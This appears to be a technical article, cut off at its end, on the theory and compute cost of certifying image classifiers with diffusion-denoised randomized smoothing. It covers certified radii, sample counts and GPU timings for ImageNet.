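# The compute cost of certifying large image classifiers with diffusion-denoised randomized smoothing

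## How a diffusion model turns an ordinary classifier into a certified one

Diffusion-denoised smoothing (DDS) adds a mathematical guarantee to the output of an image classifier, a neural network that assigns a label to a picture. It guarantees that no change to the picture below a stated size can change the label, and the user sets the small probability that this guarantee is wrong. DDS uses two networks that other people have already trained, an ordinary classifier and a diffusion model (the type of network behind many image generators), without changing either. The heavy computation comes during certification, which takes thousands of runs of both networks for a single image.

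### Adversarial examples

Given a photograph $x$ that a network labels correctly, an attacker can usually find a perturbation $\delta$ so small that $x+\delta$ looks the same to a person, yet the network assigns it a different label. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Researchers often measure the size of the perturbation by its $\ell_2$ norm, or Euclidean length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel's colour values. By convention, colour values are first scaled to the range 0 to 1. On that scale, a perturbation of norm 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), who introduced DDS in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*,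 note that modern classifiers often have close to 0% accuracy against perturbations of norm 0.5.

Many early defences were training recipes that withstood the attacks of their day, but stronger attacks later broke most of them. A certified defence comes with a proof that the label stays constant everywhere within some distance of the input, so no future attack within that distance can succeed. Such proofs are hard to produce for large networks. As of 2019, no exact verification method had handled networks with more than roughly 100,000 activations (internal values), which is far too small for ImageNet, the standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

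### Randomized smoothing and its radius

Randomized smoothing gets around the scaling problem by never analysing the inside of the network. It starts from a base classifier $f$, which can be any function from images to labels, and defines a new, smoothed classifier $g$. Add Gaussian noise to the image, meaning an independent random value from a bell curve of standard deviation $\sigma$ for each colour value, and record the label that $f$ returns. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that comes up most often over all possible draws of the noise:

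$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; \Pr\left[f(x + \sigma z) = c\right], \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

Write $p_A$ for the probability of the winning label. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ returns the same label for every perturbed input $x+\delta$ whose perturbation is shorter than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

Here $R$ is the certified radius, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. At $\sigma = 0.5$, a label that wins 84% of the noisy copies has a radius of 0.5. A radius of 1.0 requires 97.7% of the copies, and a radius of 1.5 requires 99.87%. Large radii therefore require either more noise or a nearly unanimous vote.

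The reason the formula holds is easiest to see with two labels, A and B. Fix a perturbation $\delta$. The only known fact about $f$ is that it returns A on a share $p_A$ of the noisy copies of $x$. The proof looks for the least favourable $f$ that fits this fact, the one that returns A as rarely as possible once the cloud of noisy copies moves from $x$ to $x+\delta$. By an argument similar to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about optimal statistical tests, that worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$, with A on the side where the cloud started. Only the noise along the direction of $\delta$ now matters, and it follows a one-dimensional bell curve of width $\sigma$. For a share $p_A$ of the copies to fall on A's side, the boundary has to sit at distance $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$ from $x$. After the shift, the share on A's side is

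$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}{\sigma}\right)$$

which stays above one half exactly as long as $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If A keeps its majority under the worst possible $f$, it keeps it under the real one.

With many labels, the full theorem also uses the probability $p_B$ of the runner-up label, and the radius becomes $\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$. Treating all the other labels as one, so that $p_B = 1 - p_A$, gives the shorter formula again. Earlier papers had proved similar guarantees with smaller radii. Cohen and colleagues showed that their radius is tight, meaning that no one can certify a larger ball from the class probabilities alone.

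The theorem holds for any $f$, whatever its size, even if it consists of several networks in a row or is itself random. DDS depends on this generality. The noise is also much larger than the attacks it guards against. A 224×224 colour image has about 150,000 values, so noise with $\sigma = 0.5$ has a typical length of about 194, while the radii in question are around 1. Cohen and colleagues suggest thinking of the random noise as drowning out the small adversarial change.

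### PREDICT and CERTIFY

When $f$ is a neural network, nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly, since it is an average over every possible draw of the noise. It has to be estimated by sampling, which is where the compute demand begins. Cohen and colleagues give two sampling procedures, which serve different purposes and need very different numbers of samples.

PREDICT runs $f$ on noisy copies of the input and counts the labels. It then uses a binomial test on the counts of the top two labels to compute the probability that a fair coin would produce a split at least as lopsided. If that probability is low enough, PREDICT returns the leading label, without a radius, and otherwise it abstains. The user sets a failure probability $\eta$ in advance, and the chance that PREDICT returns a label other than $g(x)$ is at most $\eta$.

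CERTIFY returns a label and a radius, or abstains. It uses a small first batch of noise samples (100 in the 2019 experiments) only to guess the winning label. It then counts how often that label appears in a second, much larger batch and uses the count to calculate a lower confidence bound on $p_A$. If the bound exceeds one half, CERTIFY puts it into the radius formula in place of $p_A$; otherwise, it abstains. The batches have to be separate because choosing a label for its high count in one batch biases that count upward. With probability at least $1-\eta$, $g$ is constant within any radius that CERTIFY returns. Cohen and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.001 and used 100,000 samples in the second batch, whereas they ran PREDICT on ImageNet with as few as 100. A radius takes so many more samples than a label because the confidence bound tightens slowly.

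The certificate covers $g$, the ideal majority vote, whereas a deployed system runs PREDICT on a finite sample. An attacker who stays just inside the certified radius cannot change the winner of the ideal vote, but can push the vote close to an even split, which makes PREDICT abstain at a high rate. For some applications, causing abstentions is a successful attack even without a wrong label.

The usual score is certified accuracy at $\varepsilon$, the share of test images that CERTIFY labels correctly, without abstaining, and with a radius of at least $\varepsilon$. Strictly, this is an approximate certified accuracy because each certificate has failure probability $\eta$, but Cohen and colleagues found the difference negligible when $\eta$ is small. A low noise level $\sigma$ gives high accuracy at small radii but no certificates at large ones. Raising $\sigma$ allows larger certified radii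 but lowers accuracy at radii near zero, because the noise obscures more of the image.

### Why an ordinary classifier needs a denoiser

The theorem's guarantee holds for an off-the-shelf classifier, but the certified radii are nearly worthless. In 150,000 dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never falls near zero, so the distributions of noisy and clean photographs hardly overlap, and a network trained only on clean photographs has not learned to classify noisy ones. It labels them erratically, so $p_A$ is small and CERTIFY abstains or returns the wrong label. Cohen and colleagues addressed this by training the base classifier on noisy images, with a separate classifier for each $\sigma$.

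For a large modern classifier that is an expensive remedy, and for a user who reaches the classifier only through a paid interface it is impossible. Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Denoised Smoothing*, left the classifier alone and put a second network in front of it. This denoiser takes the noisy image and outputs an estimate of the clean one, which the classifier then labels as usual. Smoothing applies to the two networks as a unit:

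$$f(x + \sigma z) = f_{\text{clf}}\left(\text{denoise}(x + \sigma z)\right)$$

In an ImageNet test with a standard ResNet-50 classifier, adding the denoiser raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 4% to 33%. The guarantee covers the smoothed combination of denoiser and classifier, and the original classifier is still as easy to fool as before when run on its own.

The denoiser removes the Gaussian noise that the defender added. It does not need to find or remove the attacker's perturbation, which is much harder. Several earlier defences tried to do that by cleaning up the input before classification, and attackers broke them. Salman and colleagues describe their method as turning adversarial defence into Gaussian denoising, a problem that engineers know how to make progress on.

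Salman and colleagues still had to train a new denoiser for each noise level, and the best training method depended on the classifier. A denoiser trained only to reproduce the clean image pixel by pixel did worse than one also tuned to preserve the classifier's label, even though the tuned denoiser left strange artefacts in the picture. On ImageNet, training with the label-preserving goal from scratch took too much compute, so they used it only for fine-tuning. When they certified four commercial image-recognition services, they used only 100 noisy copies per image to stay within budget.

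### What a diffusion model learns

A diffusion model is a denoiser for every noise level at once. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set up the version on which DDS builds. Training begins with a fixed recipe for ruining an image over 1,000 small steps, each of which shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, until only noise is left. Because sums of Gaussians are Gaussian, there is no need to run the steps one by one. The image at step $t$ follows directly from the clean image $x$:

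$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,z, \qquad z \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last, and the list of its values is the model's noise schedule. (Ho and colleagues write this quantity with a bar over the letter. Carlini and colleagues drop the bar.)

During training, the computer picks a random image, a random step $t$ and random noise $z$, forms the noisy image $x_t$, and gives the network $x_t$ and $t$. The network outputs a guess $\hat z$ of the noise, and its loss is the squared difference between $z$ and $\hat z$. Ho and colleagues also tried having the network predict the clean image, but early on this led to worse samples. The survey *Generative Models* (2026) explains that predicting noise is preferred because the noise has the same simple statistics at every step, while the image is almost invisible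 late in the noising process and so very hard to reconstruct whole.

Nothing is lost by this choice, since the equation for $x_t$ can be solved for $x$. Putting in the predicted noise gives an estimate of the clean image:

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat z}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

The network can do this in one evaluation at any step $t$. DDS normally stops after that evaluation, which is called one-shot denoising. An image generator instead starts from pure noise and runs the network hundreds of times or more, using each output only to move back a single step.

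### The DDS algorithm

Smoothing and diffusion add noise in slightly different ways. Smoothing leaves the image at full strength and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A diffusion model expects an image shrunk by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ with noise of variance $1-\alpha_t$. Carlini and colleagues observed that multiplying the smoothed image by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ turns one into the other, provided that the variances agree:

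$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\alpha_t}$$

This is the only new mathematics in the method, which reportedly fits in under 15 lines of code. The steps for one noise sample are as follows.

1. Find the step $t$ at which the schedule satisfies the equation above. This happens once per noise level, not once per sample.
2. Add Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image and multiply the result by $\sqrt{\alpha_t}$.
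3. Run the diffusion model once, at step $t$, and compute the estimate $\hat{x}$ of the clean image.
4. Run the classifier on $\hat{x}$ and add one to the count for the label it returns.

PREDICT or CERTIFY then repeats steps 2 to 4 with fresh noise and uses the counts as before. The proofs still hold because the denoiser and classifier together are another base classifier.

One practical trap lies in the units. Results in this field refer to images scaled to $[0,1]$, while the diffusion models take images scaled to $[-1,1]$. The second range is twice as wide, so the same noise is numerically twice as large on it. Suppose that the user wants $\sigma = 0.5$ on the $[0,1]$ scale. On the model's scale this is 1.0, and the matching equation gives $\alpha_t = 1/(1+1.0^2) = 0.5$. The ImageNet denoiser in DDS is a model that Dhariwal and Nichol built for *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*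 (2021), which uses 1,000 steps and a linear schedule. With the linear schedule of Ho and colleagues, where the noise variance added per step rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02, $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.5 at about step 259. The same calculation for the three noise levels that papers usually report gives:

| $\sigma$ on $[0,1]$ | $\sigma$ on $[-1,1]$ | $\alpha_t$ | Matching step (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
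| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.8 | about 145 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | about 259 |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.2 | about 397 |

Forgetting the factor of 2 at $\sigma = 0.5$ would give step 145, which sets the network for half the noise actually in the image. Conversely, a certified radius calculated on the $[-1,1]$ scale must be divided by 2 before comparison with published figures.

The denoising formula also simplifies when $\sigma = 0.5$. Since $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the two square roots cancel, and $\hat{x}$ is the noisy image, on the model's scale, minus the noise that the network predicts.

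The step number depends on the schedule, so it can differ between models. Nichol and Dhariwal proposed a cosine schedule in *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021) because the linear one destroys small images too early. On a cosine schedule, $\alpha_t$ reaches 0.5 near step 500 of 1,000. A formula gives the step for most schedules, and a simple numerical search will always find it because $\alpha_t$ only decreases.

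A single diffusion model covers every $\sigma$ that a user might choose, whereas Salman and colleagues needed a separate denoiser for each. Training on noise levels that the test never uses also makes the model a better denoiser. Carlini and colleagues trained seven diffusion models on different ranges of noise, using CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 32×32-pixel images, and measured how accurately an ordinary classifier labeled the one-shot output. On images with $\sigma = 0.5$, accuracy was 60.1% with a diffusion model trained on that noise level alone, 68.1% with one trained on three levels (0.25, 0.5 and 1.0), and 72.3% with standard training over the full range. The pattern weakened only at $\sigma = 1.0$, where the full range did slightly worse than training on noise up to 1.0 (44.8% against 46.0%), but I think that gap is too small to interpret.

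At high noise, the output $\hat{x}$ is blurry and lacks fine detail. Running the denoiser for many steps restores sharpness, but with the standard random procedure the restored detail is often wrong, and Carlini and colleagues found that classifiers did better on the blurry one-shot images. Even those differ from the classifier's training images. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes a loss of accuracy to this mismatch and proposes training the base classifier to withstand it. The reported gains in certified accuracy extend to ImageNet, but the method can no longer use an off-the-shelf classifier without further training.

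### The cost of one certificate

Since DDS does the same work for every noise sample, the compute needed to certify one image has a simple form:

**cost per certificate = N × (denoiser passes × cost per denoiser pass + classifier passes × cost per classifier pass)**

$N$ is the number of noise samples, a pass is one forward evaluation of a network, and the brackets contain the passes for one noise sample. In the basic version of DDS, both pass counts are 1. Carlini and colleagues used $N = 10{,}000$ on ImageNet, so each certificate took 10,000 runs of a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and 10,000 runs of a classifier with 305 million. The small first batch in CERTIFY adds about 1% if it has 100 samples. The same identity applies to PREDICT with a smaller $N$. At 100 samples, a prediction without a certificate takes a hundredth as many passes as a 10,000-sample certificate.

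Noise samples are independent, so a user with enough hardware can process them in parallel and get the answer sooner, although the total computation stays the same. Multiple denoiser passes on one sample must run in sequence, because each takes the previous one's output as input, so they increase both the waiting time and the total computation. An image that fails to certify takes as much computation as one that succeeds, because the standard form of CERTIFY draws all its samples before it calculates the bound.

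The identity leaves out training, which others have already done for the networks DDS uses. Dhariwal and Nichol list 916 V100-days (days of work for one Nvidia V100 processor) for their largest training run of a guided ImageNet generator at 256×256 pixels. That training is done only once, but certification requires more compute for every image. For the 1,000 test images and three noise levels in the DDS paper's ImageNet evaluation, the identity gives 30 million passes through each network.

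## The cost of one noise sample

On ImageNet, the denoiser pass in basic DDS takes far more compute than the classifier pass. Together they take roughly 20 to 60 milliseconds per noise sample on GPUs of the Nvidia A100's generation. That range depends partly on how one interprets the only ImageNet timing in the original DDS paper, which is 1.5 seconds "per image" at a batch size of 32. The two natural readings of that figure differ by a factor of 32.

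### The two networks

The 552-million-parameter denoiser that Carlini and colleagues used on ImageNet works on 256×256-pixel images. It is class-unconditional, so its only inputs are the noisy image and the step number. A class-conditional model also needs the image's label, which is unknown in DDS until the classifier has run.

The classifier is BEiT-large, a vision transformer with 305 million parameters that labels 88.6% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. It cuts the image into square patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers (a token) and processes all the tokens together in a stack of layers. DDS uses a version of BEiT-large that takes 512×512-pixel images, according to *DiffSmooth* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later method that builds on DDS. The software therefore has to enlarge each denoised image to four times as many pixels before classifying it, which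 adds no detail.

The number of multiply–accumulates is a better measure of a network's compute than its parameter count, because a network can use the same parameter thousands of times in one pass. A multiply–accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and GPU makers count it as two operations. The counts below are sums over the layers of each published architecture. For the diffusion model, the same tally gives 552 million parameters, which is a useful check on it.

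| Network | Input size | Parameters | Multiply–accumulates per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 256×256 | 552 million | about 1,120 billion |
| BEiT-large, as in DDS | 512×512 | 305 million | about 362 billion |
| BEiT-large at a lower resolution | 224×224 | about 305 million | about 62 billion |
| ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 26 million | about 4 billion |

The denoiser has 1.8 times as many parameters as the classifier but does 3.1 times as much arithmetic because of its architecture. It is a U-Net, a network built mostly from convolutions, which are small filters that slide across the image and reuse the same weights at every position. The first half of the U-Net processes the image at 256×256, then at successively halved resolutions down to 8×8. The second half works back up to 256×256 because the network has to output a noise estimate for every pixel. A classifier outputs only one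 label, so it can discard spatial detail early and never restore it.

This distributes the computation unevenly across layers. One 3×3 convolution with 256 channels in and out has about 590,000 parameters, or 0.1% of the network's total. At full resolution, the network applies it at 65,536 positions, which takes 39 billion multiply–accumulates. A 3×3 convolution at the bottom of the U, with 1,024 channels in and out, has sixteen times as many parameters but needs only 0.6 billion multiply–accumulates because the network applies it at just 64 positions. Over the whole network, the layers at 256×256 contain about 2% of the parameters and account for 54% of the arithmetic, while the layers at 16×16 and 8×8 contain nearly three quarters of the parameters and account for about 5%.

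BEiT-large spreads its computation more evenly. It divides a 512×512 image into 1,024 patches of 16×16 pixels, each represented by one token, and adds an extra token that it uses for the label. Applying nearly every parameter once to each token takes about 310 billion multiply–accumulates. Attention, which compares each token with all the others, takes another 52 billion.

One noise sample therefore takes about 1,480 billion multiply–accumulates, or 3 trillion operations. A certificate with $N = 10{,}000$ takes about $3 \times 10^{16}$.

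### Measured times

The clearest published breakdown comes from Zhang and colleagues, who timed the certification of one ImageNet image with 10,000 noise samples on a single Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation GPU. They used the same type of 256×256 unconditional diffusion model and a ResNet-50 classifier. The run took 564 seconds, with 553 spent on denoising and 11 on classification. Each noise sample therefore took about 55 milliseconds for the denoiser pass and 1.1 milliseconds for the classifier pass.

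They also timed runs with several classifier passes per denoised image, which their method uses because the classifier needs little compute. With 21 passes per image, the total rose to only 776 seconds. Each additional round of 10,000 classifier passes therefore added about 11 seconds, which agrees with the direct measurement.

On these figures denoising takes 98% of the time, but its share is lower in the original DDS set-up because the classifier there is much larger. BEiT-large at 512×512 does about ninety times as much arithmetic as ResNet-50, which is small by current standards, and accounts for around 24% of the original pair's total. A more efficient denoiser could therefore cut the compute for an original DDS sample by at most about three quarters. With BEiT-large at 224×224, the resolution Zhang and colleagues used to fine-tune it, the classifier's share falls to about 5%.

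Operation counts also predict running time only roughly. ResNet-50 does 0.4% of the arithmetic in the A6000 test but takes 2% of the time. Small networks often use a GPU less efficiently than large ones because moving data and starting each layer take up more of their running time.

More recently, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran DDS on one Nvidia A800 for *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*. The A800 is a variant of the A100 with slower links between GPUs, which don't affect a single-GPU run. A certificate with 10,000 noise samples took 3 minutes 52 seconds, or about 23 milliseconds per sample. Their classifier was a vision transformer with about 90 million parameters, much smaller than BEiT-large. If it ran at the usual 224×224 pixels, it did about 18 billion multiply–accumulates per pass, so denoising would take nearly all of the 23 milliseconds.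 At the same speed per operation, BEiT-large at 512×512 would have raised the total to about 31 milliseconds.

In the same tests, Lei and colleagues timed ordinary randomized smoothing, using a classifier trained directly on noisy images and no denoiser. It took 1 minute 20 seconds for 100,000 noise samples, or 0.8 milliseconds per sample. DDS took about 29 times as long per sample, so a DDS certificate took almost three times as long as an ordinary one even though it used a tenth as many samples.

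### What "1.5 seconds per image" refers to

Carlini and colleagues report an overall latency of 1.5 seconds per image for the joint denoise-then-classify model, on an A100 at a batch size of 32. Taken literally, that figure means each noise sample takes 1.5 seconds of GPU time, so a certificate using 10,000 samples takes 15,000 seconds, or 4.2 hours, on one GPU.

Latency, however, normally means the time between submitting an input and getting the result. A GPU processes a batch of 32 images together and returns all the results at about the same moment, so if the batch takes 1.5 seconds, every image in it has a latency of 1.5 seconds. On this reading, each noise sample accounts for 1/32 of that time, or 47 milliseconds, and a certificate takes just under 8 minutes.

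(A third possibility, that "image" means a fully certified test image, is easy to rule out. Doing $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations in 1.5 seconds would require more than sixty times the A100's peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.)

The 1.5 seconds is much more likely to be the time for a batch than for a single noise sample. Nvidia rates the A100 at 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit arithmetic and 19.5 trillion for standard 32-bit arithmetic. A noise sample needs 3 trillion operations, so at 1.5 seconds per sample the GPU would do 2 trillion per second, which is 0.6% of its 16-bit peak and about a tenth of its 32-bit peak. At 47 milliseconds per sample it would do about 63 trillion per second, or 20% of its 16-bit peak, which is ordinary for large networks. A slow step outside the networks, such as resizing images on the main processor, could explain the lower speed, but only if it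 took up almost all of the 1.5 seconds.

CIFAR-10 provides another check. For that benchmark the DDS paper reports a throughput of 825 images per second on an A100 at a batch size of 1,000, using a 50-million-parameter diffusion model and an 87-million-parameter vision transformer. There is no similar ambiguity here, since throughput already counts every image in the batch. Each CIFAR-10 noise sample took 1.2 milliseconds. The two later papers also timed both benchmarks, so it is possible to compare how much more an ImageNet sample costs than a CIFAR-10 sample in each case:

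| Test | CIFAR-10 sample | ImageNet sample | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000, 2023 | 0.97 ms | 56 ms | 58 |
| A800, 2025 | 0.52 ms | 23 ms | 45 |
| A100, 2022, if 1.5 s is for a batch of 32 | 1.2 ms | 47 ms | 39 |
| A100, 2022, if 1.5 s is for one sample | 1.2 ms | 1,500 ms | about 1,240 |

The A800 figure for CIFAR-10 assumes 100,000 noise samples per certificate, the standard number on that benchmark. The classifiers differ from row to row, so the ratios should not agree exactly. In the original DDS networks, the ImageNet pair does about 57 times as much arithmetic per sample as the CIFAR-10 pair, based on a count of their layers. The ratio of 1,240 is much harder to reconcile with that estimate than the ratio of 39.

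Reading the 1.5 seconds as the time for a whole batch is still an inference, because the DDS paper does not state what the figure covers and neither of the later papers discusses it. But the later papers' measurements on similar hardware are within about a factor of two of 47 milliseconds, and 27 to 65 times shorter than 1.5 seconds. Tens of milliseconds per sample is therefore a reasonable planning estimate for DDS, and timing a single batch on the intended hardware would check it before a large run.

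### The bill for a full evaluation

The choice of reading matters most for a whole test set, such as the 3,000 certificates in the DDS paper's ImageNet evaluation.

| | If 1.5 s is for one sample | If 1.5 s is for a batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One noise sample | 1.5 s | 47 ms |
| One certificate ($N = 10{,}000$) | 4.2 GPU-hours | 7.8 GPU-minutes |
| 1,000 images at one noise level | about 4,200 GPU-hours | about 130 GPU-hours |
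| 1,000 images at three noise levels | 12,500 GPU-hours | about 390 GPU-hours |

Under the literal reading, the evaluation would take 521 days on one GPU, compared with 16 under the batch reading. An industrial laboratory could run either (three of the paper's six authors worked at Google), so the totals alone don't settle which reading is correct. For a university group with a few GPUs, though, the difference would determine whether it could repeat the experiment. Two such groups ran their own versions. The same 3,000 certificates would take 470 GPU-hours on an A6000 at the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, and 193 on an A800 at the speed Lei and colleagues measured with the smaller classifier.

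Both of those papers certified 500 images rather than 1,000, which halves the compute. Certifying all 50,000 images in the ImageNet validation set would take 50 times as much compute as certifying 1,000. On the batch reading, that is about 6,500 A100-hours for one noise level and 19,500 for three. This is a practical reason to report certified accuracy on a subset, but a subset gives a less precise estimate. With 500 images, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so a gap of one or two points between two methods may be due to chance.

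GPU rental prices change often, so the costs here are for an A100 at $1 per hour and scale in proportion to the hourly price. On the batch reading, a certificate costs about 13 cents and the full evaluation about $390. On the literal reading, a certificate costs $4.17 and the evaluation $12,500. These figures cover only GPU time and assume the GPU is always busy.

### What changes the figure

The two timings, 47 milliseconds on an A100 and 23 milliseconds on an A800, differ by a factor of two, although the chips are nearly identical. The smaller classifier in the A800 run accounts for a factor of about 1.3, and other differences, including batch size, numerical precision and software, account for the remaining factor of about 1.5.

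**Batch size.** Processing images in large enough batches keeps a GPU's thousands of arithmetic units busy. Carlini and colleagues used batches of 32 on ImageNet, and Lei and colleagues used batches of 100. DDS can fill these batches from a single photograph, which supplies 10,000 independent copies. Memory limits the batch size. At full resolution, one 256-channel layer in the denoiser outputs 16.8 million values per image, which take up 34 megabytes in 16-bit format, or 3.4 gigabytes for a batch of 100. A U-Net also has to keep several such outputs from its first half for use in its second. Lei and colleagues could run the classical methods, which have no denoiser, in batches of 4,000.

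Larger batches reduce the GPU time per sample only until the GPU is fully occupied. They also take longer to finish, so latency can rise even as the GPU time per sample falls. A timing is therefore of little use for estimating compute if the batch size is missing or unclear.

**Numerical precision.** The A100's peak speed is sixteen times higher in 16-bit arithmetic than in standard 32-bit arithmetic, and Nvidia's intermediate TF32 format reaches half the 16-bit rate. Even at its peak standard 32-bit speed, an A100 would need about 150 milliseconds for one noise sample. If the batch reading is right, the original experiment must therefore have used a faster format for at least most of its arithmetic. The smoothing theorem allows any base classifier, so it still holds when the networks' weights and intermediate values are rounded more coarsely. The certificate applies to the lower-precision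 networks, so the deployed system has to use them too. Certified accuracy could still fall if the rounding causes more wrong votes.

**Image resolution.** The classifier and the denoiser run at separate resolutions, and the denoiser's has the larger effect on total compute. Moving BEiT-large from 512×512 to 224×224 cuts the classifier's arithmetic by a factor of nearly six, but the total for a noise sample falls by only 20%. The work in each of the denoiser's convolutions is proportional to the number of pixels, so the same U-Net at 512×512 would need at least four times as many operations, or about 4,500 billion multiply–accumulates per pass. Certifying larger photographs would therefore add compute mainly in the denoiser, unless it is replaced with one of the faster denoisers that later work has trained for this purpose.

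**Software.** Lei and colleagues credit libraries such as xFormers, which speeds up attention in transformers, for their own model's low running time. Their model, a single vision transformer the same size as the classifier in their DDS test, processed 10,000 noise samples in 6 seconds, while the DDS run took 232 seconds. Better attention code can therefore save little time in DDS with a classifier of that size, since most of the denoiser's time is spent on convolutions. It could save more in the original set-up, where the classifier is larger and handles 1,025 tokens per image.

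**Newer GPUs.** All the timings above come from GPUs of the A100's generation. Nvidia rates the next generation's H100 at about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 3.2 times the A100's figure. If DDS used the same share of the H100's peak speed as of the A100's, a noise sample would take about 15 milliseconds, a certificate 2.5 minutes and the 3,000-certificate evaluation about 120 GPU-hours. The real gain is likely to be smaller, because memory speed rose less than arithmetic speed between the two chips, and parts of a U-Net, such as the steps that rescale each layer's output, spend most of their time moving data. A newer GPU also usually costs more per hour, so the cost would fall by less than the running time.

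## How many noise samples a prediction or a certificate needs

The smoothed classifier can return a label after as few as 11 noise samples, because it only needs evidence that one class gets the most votes. An ImageNet certificate normally takes 10,000 samples. Its radius depends on how close the winning class's share of the votes is to 100%, and showing that votes for other classes are rare takes many samples.

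### The confidence bound

Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ noisy copies receive the label that CERTIFY is testing. The share $k/N$ is an estimate of $p_A$, but it may be too high by luck. CERTIFY therefore replaces it with the Clopper–Pearson lower bound, which is the value of $p$ that solves

$$\sum_{i=k}^{N} \binom{N}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{N-i} = \eta$$

The left side is the probability of getting $k$ or more votes if each copy receives the label with probability $p$. It rises with $p$, so for any $p_A$ below the solution, a count this high would have probability less than $\eta$. The bound therefore exceeds the true $p_A$ with probability at most $\eta$, for any classifier and any $N$. Most papers write $\alpha$ for this failure probability, but here $\alpha_t$ already stands for the noise schedule. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate of $p_A$ can produce a false certificate.

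With $\eta = 0.001$, 9,000 votes out of 10,000 give a bound of 0.890 instead of 0.900, which lowers the radius from 1.28σ to 1.23σ. The table shows how the certified radius depends on $N$ when the label wins 90%, 99% or all of the votes.

| $N$ | 90% of votes | 99% of votes | All votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.75σ | 1.35σ | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 1.11σ | 1.98σ | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 1.23σ | 2.21σ | 3.20σ |
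| 100,000 | 1.26σ | 2.29σ | 3.81σ |
| No sampling error | 1.28σ | 2.33σ | unlimited |

If 90% of the votes on an image go to one class, 10,000 samples give 96% of the radius that unlimited sampling would give. More samples mainly help images whose votes are almost unanimous.

### The ceiling on the radius

The last column of the table is a hard limit. If all $N$ copies agree, only the $i = N$ term remains in the sum, so the equation becomes $p^N = \eta$ and the bound is $\eta^{1/N}$. The largest radius that CERTIFY can return is therefore

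$$R_{\max} = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\eta^{1/N}\right)$$

This limit applies even to a classifier that returns the same label for every input, whose true radius is infinite. After $N$ unanimous votes, the probability of a different label could still be as high as about $6.9/N$ at $\eta = 0.001$. This bound shrinks in proportion to the number of samples, but the tail of a normal distribution thins out so quickly that each tenfold increase in samples adds less radius than the one before. Going from 100 samples to 1,000 raises the maximum certifiable radius by 0.96σ, the next factor of ten adds 0.74σ, and the one after that adds 0.61σ. Cohen and colleagues put the number of samples needed for a radius of 4σ at roughly 100,000, but it is closer to 218,000. That many samples would take 2.8 GPU-hours per image at the 47 milliseconds per DDS sample estimated above for an A100.

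At a failure probability of $\eta = 0.001$, up to one in every 1,000 certificates is expected to be false. Reducing $\eta$ to one in a million would lower the largest radius that 10,000 samples can certify only slightly, from 3.20σ to 2.99σ.

The ceiling explains several entries in the published ImageNet results for DDS, which Carlini and colleagues computed with 10,000 samples.

| σ | Ceiling at 10,000 samples | Ceiling at 100,000 samples |
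|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.91 |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 3.81 |

They report 0% certified accuracy at radius 1.0 for σ = 0.25 and at radius 2.0 for σ = 0.5. Both radii are above the ceiling, so any classifier would have scored zero. Using 100,000 samples wouldn't have changed either entry, because none of the radii they report (0.5, 1.0, 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0) lies between the ceiling for their sample count and the ceiling for 100,000 at any of these noise levels.

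The extra samples could matter for two other entries, radius 3.0 at σ = 1.0 and radius 1.5 at σ = 0.5. Both radii equal 3σ, which requires a lower bound on $p_A$ of 99.87%. With 10,000 samples, an image reaches that bound only if at most 3 votes go to other classes. With 100,000, about 100 can, or 10 per 10,000. If 0.1% of an image's noisy copies are assigned to other classes, its true radius is 3.09σ, and it has about a 1% chance of being certified at 3σ with 10,000 samples and slightly better than an even chance with 100,000. An image needs a true radius of about 3.4σ to have an even chance with 10,000 samples.

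DDS reached 13.1% certified accuracy at radius 3.0, against 12% for the noise-trained classifier of Cohen and colleagues. DDS was at a disadvantage in this comparison because Cohen and colleagues used more samples, 100,000. The certified accuracies alone don't show how much DDS would gain from the same number, since that depends on how many images have between 4 and 10 dissenting votes per 10,000.

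### Why ImageNet papers use 10,000 samples

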